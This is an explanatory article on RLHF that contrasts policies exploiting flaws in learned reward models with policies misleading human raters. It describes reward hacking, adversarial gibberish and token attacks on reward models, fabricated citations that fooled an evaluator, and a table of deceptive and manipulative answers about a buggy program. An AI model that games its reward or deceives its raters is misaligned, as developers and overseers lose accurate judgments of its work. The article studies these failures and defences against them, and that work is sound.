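# Exploiting learned reward models versus persuading human raters

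## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people judge to be good. Developers collect human judgments on a sample of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

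Because the score is only a prediction of human judgment, a bad response can score highly for two reasons. The prediction may be wrong because the response exploits a flaw peculiar to the network, even though anyone who read it would reject it. Or the prediction may be correct because the response misleads people into approving of it. Exploiting the network's flaws resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a trained network give a badly wrong output, while misleading readers resembles persuasion. The two problems also need different remedies, since a reward model that predicts people more accurately has fewer flaws to exploit but still gives high scores to responses that fool people.

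The method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's choices between pairs of short segments of behavior to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some new behaviors. Saving human time is still the reason for having a reward model, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the language-model version in the same way, with a model supplying the reward so that people seldom have to.

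### Collecting comparisons

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained language model GPT-3, is a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. These raters wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses from the models. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

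One reason to collect comparisons is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons also avoid the inconsistency of numerical scores.

Comparisons between responses carry limited information. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown and may still be wrong. Raters also disagree. Those who labeled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

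### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers remove the last layer, which produced next-word probabilities, and substitute a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to raters' choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

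$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the network weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For a single comparison, the quantity to reduce (the loss) is −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

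Suppose a rater prefers A, but the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 38 percent, and the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has size 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so one gradient descent step of size 1 raises A's score to 1.12 and lowers B's to 0.38. A now leads by 0.74, which raises its predicted chance of being preferred to 68 percent and reduces the loss to 0.39.

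With only one comparison, training could keep increasing A's lead over B forever, because a bigger lead always lowers the loss. Disagreement among raters limits the lead. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best fit is a lead of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which gives a predicted 70 percent preference for A. The lead is the same whether all ten raters waver or seven firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises this as a general weakness of RLHF, since a single reward function cannot always summarize raters whose preferences vary.

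Real training changes the network's weights rather than a list of scores, so each comparison also changes the scores of other responses that share features with A or B. This lets the reward model score responses nobody has compared, but it also lets errors spread. On ordinary responses, reward models predict raters' choices about as well as one could hope. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted 72 percent of choices by the raters whose data they were trained on and 70 percent of choices by other raters. Both figures are close to the rate at which two raters agree.

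The scores have no natural zero, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The constant could even differ from one prompt to the next, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had many reward models to compare in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and they recentered each one so that the starting policy averaged zero.

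### Raising the score

The last stage is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The algorithm draws a prompt, samples a response from the policy, obtains the reward model's score, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under this pressure alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drift. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used, the full reward is

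$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the policy being trained, π_start(y | x) is its probability under the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point.

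The penalty can be small. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so if training makes a response 100 times as probable as it was, the penalty on that response is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.09 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 52 percent, so a slight improvement in predicted approval can offset the penalty for a large shift in behavior.

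According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. How much protection this gives is less clear. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on their stand-in for true quality as stopping training early, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

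As of 2026, most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty of this kind, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the best practices for limiting drift are different in that setting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

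### Who reads the rewarded responses

People rarely read the responses a model produces during reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one response and one score. They used about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses per prompt, and no human labels at this stage. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of responses that came mostly from earlier versions of the policy, which had trained only on demonstrations.

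In the standard pipeline, no person sees most of the responses that earn reward. People influence the policy mainly through labels they gave earlier to other responses. The difference between exploiting a reward model and persuading a rater depends on this, because a response cannot change the mind of a rater who never reads it. If this kind of training makes a policy better at misleading people, it probably does so indirectly, because raters once approved of misleading responses and the reward model learned to give high rewards to new ones. A response that exploits a flaw specific to the reward model can earn reward even if raters never approved of anything like it, and nobody can object until someone looks at it. Developers can shorten that delay, but not eliminate it, by sending fresh responses to raters and retraining the reward model.

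### Three rewards and the gap between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that "reward" can refer to. It studies two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs, and measures each quantity differently.

| Quantity | Meaning | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, R* | How good the response is by the standard the developers care about | Agreement with three to five readers who had no time limit | Success on all of the problem's tests, 34 on average |
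| Rater approval, R-human | The verdict people give under their actual limits | A paid evaluator's verdict within 3 minutes | A computer science or engineering student's verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training reward, R-train | The score that the training algorithm raises | The output of a reward model | Success on the two simplest tests |

The programming column shows that R-train does not have to come from a reward model. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train one. They had noticed that evaluators tended to check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing two. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts more strongly than full correctness did (0.59 compared with 0.49).

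The distance between the training reward and true quality splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^{*} = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^{*})$$

The subtraction makes sense only if all three quantities are on the same scale, and raw reward-model scores are not, because they are fixed only up to a shift. A convenient common scale is the probability of approval, meaning the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to a reference response to the same prompt. For R-train, the Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability, and any constant added to the scores cancels. For R-human, it is the share of raters who prefer the new response under working conditions. For R*, it is the share of careful judges who would prefer it given all the time and knowledge they need.

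Suppose the reward model scores a response 2.2 above the reference, which corresponds to a predicted 90 percent chance that a rater will prefer it. If 60 percent of actual raters prefer it but only 20 percent of careful judges do, the prediction is 70 percentage points above the careful judges' rate. Of this gap, 30 points are model-only error, because the reward model overrates the response relative to raters. The other 40 points are inherited error, because the raters overrate it too.

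The identity holds by definition, so it doesn't show what causes the errors. Its two parts can also cancel. If raters overrate a response by 0.30 and the reward model underrates it by 0.30 relative to the raters, the training reward is correct by accident. The parts change during training, since a reward model can predict raters well on the responses they compared and badly on those that a later policy produces.

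R-human depends on what raters are told to value as well as on their limits. While collecting the training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they reversed the order because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Part of the gap between R-human and R* in that project therefore came from the developers' choice of instructions rather than from the raters' failings.

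### Raters and users

Language models get feedback from two groups of people, paid raters and users. Lambert describes how developers buy raters' comparisons from specialized vendors, agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, and receive the data in weekly batches. Users give feedback while using a product, by clicking thumbs up or down or by picking one of two responses shown side by side. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models.

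A rater usually judges the answer to somebody else's question. Most InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could interpret a prompt differently than its writer intended. Users rating responses to their own prompts know what they meant, but they may prefer responses that agree with their opinions. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the danger of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them.

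In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they are much less convinced by the experimental evidence that training on paid raters' feedback does the same.

### Two undeserved rewards

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. As they optimized further against a reward model, raters' opinion of the summaries fell while the preference predicted by the reward model stayed high. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, one very heavily optimized policy produced a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appears in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge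 and a lost job.

The other response comes from the question-answering task of Wen and colleagues. When asked what redirecting funds toward open-access journals would do, the policy chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. It supported this with what look like quotations from economic studies, including researchers' names and gains of billions of dollars a year for the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify the evidence as fabricated. Even if the figures were real, they would describe national economies, not publishers' income. The evaluator had the passage at hand and stood to earn twice as much for a correct verdict, but approved the answer and commented: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

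Researchers dispute how often ordinary training produces responses like this. Chandna and colleagues attribute much of the experiment's result to bugs. The policy had trained on passages cut to a small fraction of their length, and the reward models received no passage, so neither was likely to favor the truth. Wen's team replied that such truncation is common and that withholding the passage simulates raters who have no time to check it.

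Neither response deserved its reward. Almost any reader would reject the gymnastics summary at a glance, but a reader who was looking for mistakes accepted the argument about journals.

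## Searching for the errors of a fixed reward model

Failures like the gymnastics summary are unsurprising, because every learned score is wrong for some inputs, and a process that tries many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring ones tends to select inputs whose scores are too high. Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem years before developers trained chatbots with reward models.

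### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see. The network then labeled the altered pictures "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. To make one from an image x, they searched for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

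$$\text{minimize } \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

Here f is the classifier, and x + r must still be a valid image. The definition still requires r to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. To a person, the altered picture looks identical to the original, but the network no longer classifies it as a panda.

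Random changes to an input rarely cause the errors that a search can find. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to images of handwritten digits to make them barely readable, the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes roughly one-sixteenth as large, chosen by search, reduced accuracy to zero. The errors occupy small pockets among the possible inputs, and random sampling almost always misses them.

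Some of these errors also carry over from one network to another. Across the digit classifiers in the study, examples built against one network produced error rates of 2 to 87 percent in the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the errors and their transfer to the networks' largely linear behavior. A linear score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if every pixel moves slightly in the direction that raises the score, thousands of tiny increases add up to a large one. Networks that learn similar weights are vulnerable to the same changes. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a network on adversarial examples reduced its errors on ordinary digits.

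### From images to rewarded text

The comparison with reward models depends on four premises. The first is that the reward model is fixed. Its weights stay the same throughout a round of reinforcement learning, so an error that earns reward once will earn it again, and training can build on it.

To find these errors, the policy must also be able to get many responses scored. A reward model can score as many as training requires, and the search needs only those scores, not the model's weights.

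A third premise is that the errors are systematic, so that a trick learned on one prompt works on others. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They searched for 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to eight competition mathematics problems. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same tokens to solutions of eight other problems raised their average from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

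Finally, the search must be able to find the errors. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring responses regardless of why they score highly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) therefore treat the policy as an adversary of the reward model, even though nobody instructs it to attack.

The analogy is imperfect, since an attack on an image must leave the picture looking the same, while a policy may write anything. The search therefore has more possible outputs to try, but it is harder to establish that the reward model has made an error. If a classifier mislabels an altered picture of a panda, it is wrong because the picture still shows a panda. But when a reward model gives a new response a higher score, the response may really be better than the old one, so somebody has to judge whether it deserves that score.

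Other features of RLHF restrict the search. The policy starts from fluent text and learns only from responses it samples, so a string it almost never produces has little chance of being reinforced. The KL penalty also discourages such strings. Suppose training made a policy almost certain to write a particular 500-token string whose tokens each originally had a probability of 1 in 1,000. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 0.02 × 500 × ln 1,000, or about 69 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of just 10 points corresponds to near-certain preference.

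### How far a search can go before quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the model's scores become unreliable. Having people rate every policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave that policy. The models are small by 2026 standards, but later researchers have kept using the design.

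The team optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

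$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The gold score starts at zero by definition. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that gain. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 as illustrative values gives the following course:

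| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and the decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. Someone who stopped at 1,000 samples would hardly notice any harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

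The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The formula fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much each method has optimized. The two methods look much more alike when their results are plotted against the proxy's score instead.

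Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold scores that optimization could reach. Making the policy larger had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

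### Goodhart's law and its varieties

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximize it. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using an existing classification of the ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart arises from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Choosing a response for its high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected gold score is

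$$E[X \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold score, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3. A higher proxy score still means a better response on average, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between score and quality breaks down outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons raters made, a reward model may learn to reward length even where extra words no longer help. On this reading, β in the formulas mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, and it declines in larger proxies because they are more robust. In a related variety, causal Goodhart, length and quality might go together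 only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Adversarial examples don't require such a strategy, because a search for higher scores can find them even if the policy has no representation of the reward model.

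The experiment leaves out errors by human raters. Because the gold model's scores define true quality, rater approval and true quality are the same in this design, and the whole gap between proxy and gold is model-only error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy that perfectly predicted the deceived viewers' ratings would show no overoptimization in their experiment, however far the policy was optimized against it.

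### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether current reward models would give high scores to text that any reader would dismiss. Their main target, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama, had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning to raise the target's score, but scrambled its output in a fixed way before the target scored it, so the search took place outside natural language. They tried two kinds of scrambling and repeated the experiment on a Skywork model built on Qwen. In each case they tested eight responses to each of 100 prompts.

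| Text scored | Mean score, Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained gibberish, first scrambling | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, second scrambling | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead implies odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a rater would prefer the gibberish. Almost no rater would, so nearly all of that prediction is model-only error.

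The controls show that the target does not give high scores to all nonsense. Random tokens scored far below real answers. With the second scrambling, the attacking model's responses averaged −18.15 before training, and only about 1 percent beat GPT-5's, so the scrambling alone did not produce the high scores either. The errors can also be narrow. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the first scrambling's responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the mean score dropped from above 30 to about 7. Szegedy and colleagues found similar pockets of error around images, and in both cases it took a search to find them.

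### What ordinary training finds

The gibberish experiment shows that such errors exist in a leading reward model and that a search using only scores can find them. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would find them, because Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty and their scrambling removed the advantage of starting from fluent text.

Weaker optimization against a reward model produces less severe errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. In their simulated setting, the over-trained policy often still wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. In tests with three leading reward models, human judges rejected the reward model's choice in about 18 to 24 percent of the pairs built from over-trained policies.

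Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail badly even when the policy's output stays readable. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the scores of a process reward model. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 percent. With a Qwen model that identifies the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps. By then the policy answered every problem with a single sentence that contained no mistakes and no mathematics: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

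To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest depended on content, which was not necessarily correct. The policy was small and could probably solve few AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its score with correct solutions.

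Readable failures are harder to notice than gibberish. A developer who looks at a handful of samples will spot "BrowserAnimationModule", but a confident, well-organized wrong proof takes work to reject, and some raters would accept it. It is also hard to separate a reward model's own errors from its raters' errors when the outputs are readable.

### Larger reward models

The simplest remedy is a larger reward model, and the evidence from Gao and colleagues supports it. Zhang and colleagues reverse this finding when they cite the same study as showing that overoptimization gets worse as reward models and their training data grow. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results with openly available models and also reports that larger proxy reward models and more data help.

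Tiwari and colleagues found a similar pattern in process reward models. The same search raised scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model to 0.95 but could not raise those from the 7-billion-parameter version above 0.35. Larger models still make these errors, however. Bukharin and colleagues designed an attack to find bad responses with high scores, and human judges confirmed 79 percent of its successes against a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

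### Ensembles

If different reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should score lower on the others. An ensemble uses several reward models and combines their scores. Suppose five models give one response the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second response 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, because a single faulty model can pull an average up. Taking the lowest score instead favors the second response, 1.5 to 1. Another conservative rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The first response has a variance of 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 its score falls to 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while the second response, with no variance, stays at 1.5.

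Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a version of Gao's design, with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, both conservative rules prevented overoptimization, while averaging failed when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

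Tests on real human preferences were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five fine-tuning runs for each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when used to select the best of 16 responses, two with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model differed less, so ensembles of them were less effective. In a best-of-n test on summaries, an automatic evaluator preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90 percent with an ensemble that had separate pretraining.

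Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. In data for training a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8 percent of both the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected, so raters showed no overall preference for lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Agreement among reward models therefore does not prove that people agree with them. In summarization, by contrast, raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. The reward models may have exaggerated a preference that they learned from people.

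Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble measures uncertainty well near its training data but poorly far away, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The penalty for disagreement is then zero where it is most needed. Pretraining each member separately also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less computation, which share most of a network among several scorers, average the weights of different reward models, or route each input to specialized parts of one model. However, sharing probably makes the scorers more likely to make the same errors.

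### Adversarial training

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors themselves and train it to avoid them. Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Human judges confirmed all of the sampled attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 percent of those on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79 percent of those on the largest model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation.

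Attacks on one reward model worked weakly or not at all on the others, whereas adversarial examples for image classifiers often transfer. Part of the difference comes from the method, which searches for responses on which two models disagree and so naturally finds errors they do not share. This also limits the defense, because the method misses any bad response that both models score highly.

To repair a model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the discovered responses to its training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before quality declined.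 The procedure took about three times the computation of ordinary RLHF, and adding many more adversarial examples made the results worse.

Resistance to one attack may not help against another. Tamber and colleagues tested this by repeatedly editing responses that raters had rejected until a reward model scored them above the preferred ones. Training the reward model on several kinds of attack, the broadest training they tried, cut the success rate of simple spelling and word changes from 93 to 63 percent. The success rate of word swaps proposed by a language model fell only from 99 to 97 percent, although the attacker needed more edits. The attacks could run for up to 512 rounds of editing, far more than most attacks use, and Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with smaller budgets makes reward models look safer than they are.

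After RLHF with a KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred policies trained with the hardened models in about 46 percent of comparisons and policies trained with an ordinary reward model in 39 to 43 percent, with the rest tied. The hardened models also kept the policies closer to their starting point. The improvement in preference is modest, and the automated judge may have weaknesses of its own.

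### Editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair reward models without retraining them. A reward model's output layer, the reward head, multiplies a list of internal features h by a list of weights w. The method collects pairs of responses for which the model wrongly prefers the worse one, and averages the difference in features between the bad and good responses. That average gives a direction associated with the error. The edit then removes some or all of the part of w that points in that direction:

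$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here P projects onto the directions found this way, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a reward model has just two features, substance and polish, with weights 1 and 0.8. A good answer with substance 2 and polish 1 scores 2.8, and a polished but bad one with substance 1 and polish 3 scores 3.4. If the error direction is pure polish, a full edit sets the weight on polish to zero, so the good answer scores 2 and the bad one scores 1. Real features don't separate this cleanly. In the experiments, removing the complete error directions helped on average, but removing only a general style direction did not.

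The edit made eight reward models prefer the better response more often on the kinds of error it targeted, by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The test pairs came largely from law and compliance. Lawyers helped prepare the good answers, and a language model introduced flaws such as invented authority or missing caveats. Larger models were not always more accurate here either. Before editing, an InternLM model with 20 billion parameters chose the better response less often than a Skywork model with 3 billion.

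Many of these flawed answers could also fool a rater without legal training, so the edit may correct some errors that reward models would otherwise learn from people. It can do so only because experts supplied the right answers. The edit also removes only directions for which someone has already collected examples, whereas a policy in training keeps searching for new ones. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models in RLHF or best-of-n sampling, so nobody yet knows how long the correction would last under such a search.

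## Changing what a human judge concludes

Repairing a reward model does not help when human raters approve of a bad answer. The error is then in the raters' judgment, and it comes from what the answer led them to see, believe or feel.

### Four ways to win approval

Persuasion here means changing a judge's verdict through what the judge perceives, believes or feels. The new verdict may be right or wrong, and nobody has to intend the change. Both a sound proof and a forged citation count as persuasion if they convince a doubtful reader. RLHF needs honest persuasion, because a good answer earns approval only if raters recognize that it is good.

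Suppose a policy has written a program that passes 18 of 20 tests and crashes whenever a customer record has no name. A rater asks whether the program is ready to use. The policy could win approval, or risk losing it, in four ways:

| Kind of persuasion | How it works | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives the judge the relevant facts, including unwelcome ones | "Not yet. It passes 18 of 20 tests and crashes if a record has no name." |
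| Selective disclosure | Makes true statements but omits a fact that would change the verdict | "It passes all 18 tests on complete records." |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | "It passes all 20 tests." |
| Manipulation | Exploits feelings or weaknesses of judgment instead of giving reasons | "Anyone with your experience can see this is solid, and every hour of delay hurts your team." |

The boundaries are not sharp. The selective answer is true, but a rater who reads it will probably infer, wrongly, that the program passed every test. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses only two categories, rational persuasion and manipulation, and counts misrepresenting information as manipulation. Keeping deception separate from manipulation is useful because the remedies differ. A log of the test results would expose the false claim about 20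 tests but would not counter the flattery.

An attempt to manipulate a rater may also fail to change the verdict, in which case it can't affect the reward. Because attempts can fail, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs or behavior changed, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants.

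### Whether persuasion needs a persuader

If raters prefer confident answers to cautious ones, reinforcement learning can produce confident answers even if the policy has no representation of a rater. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing verdicts, but they have no agreed way to establish what a network intends. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that persuasion may not require much planning either, based on experiments that included OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what someone else believes and wants.

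Some definitions of deception also leave out intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) does not strictly require a system to have the goal of producing false beliefs. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), borrows from research on animal signaling and defines deception as a signal that gives the receiver a false belief and leads to an action that benefits the sender. A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes fits this definition because birds mistake it for a wasp and avoid it, even though it has no plan to fool them.

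The objection to the word "persuasion" is that only an agent can persuade. A stick half under water looks bent, but the water has not persuaded anyone. On this view, "persuasion" without a persuader is only a metaphor, and a harmful one if it suggests a scheming machine or shifts blame away from developers. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accordingly defines deception by an AI system as an intentional act. Writers on manipulation disagree about how much intention manipulation requires. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) contrasts Susser and colleagues, who require intentional and covert influence, with Baron, who requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

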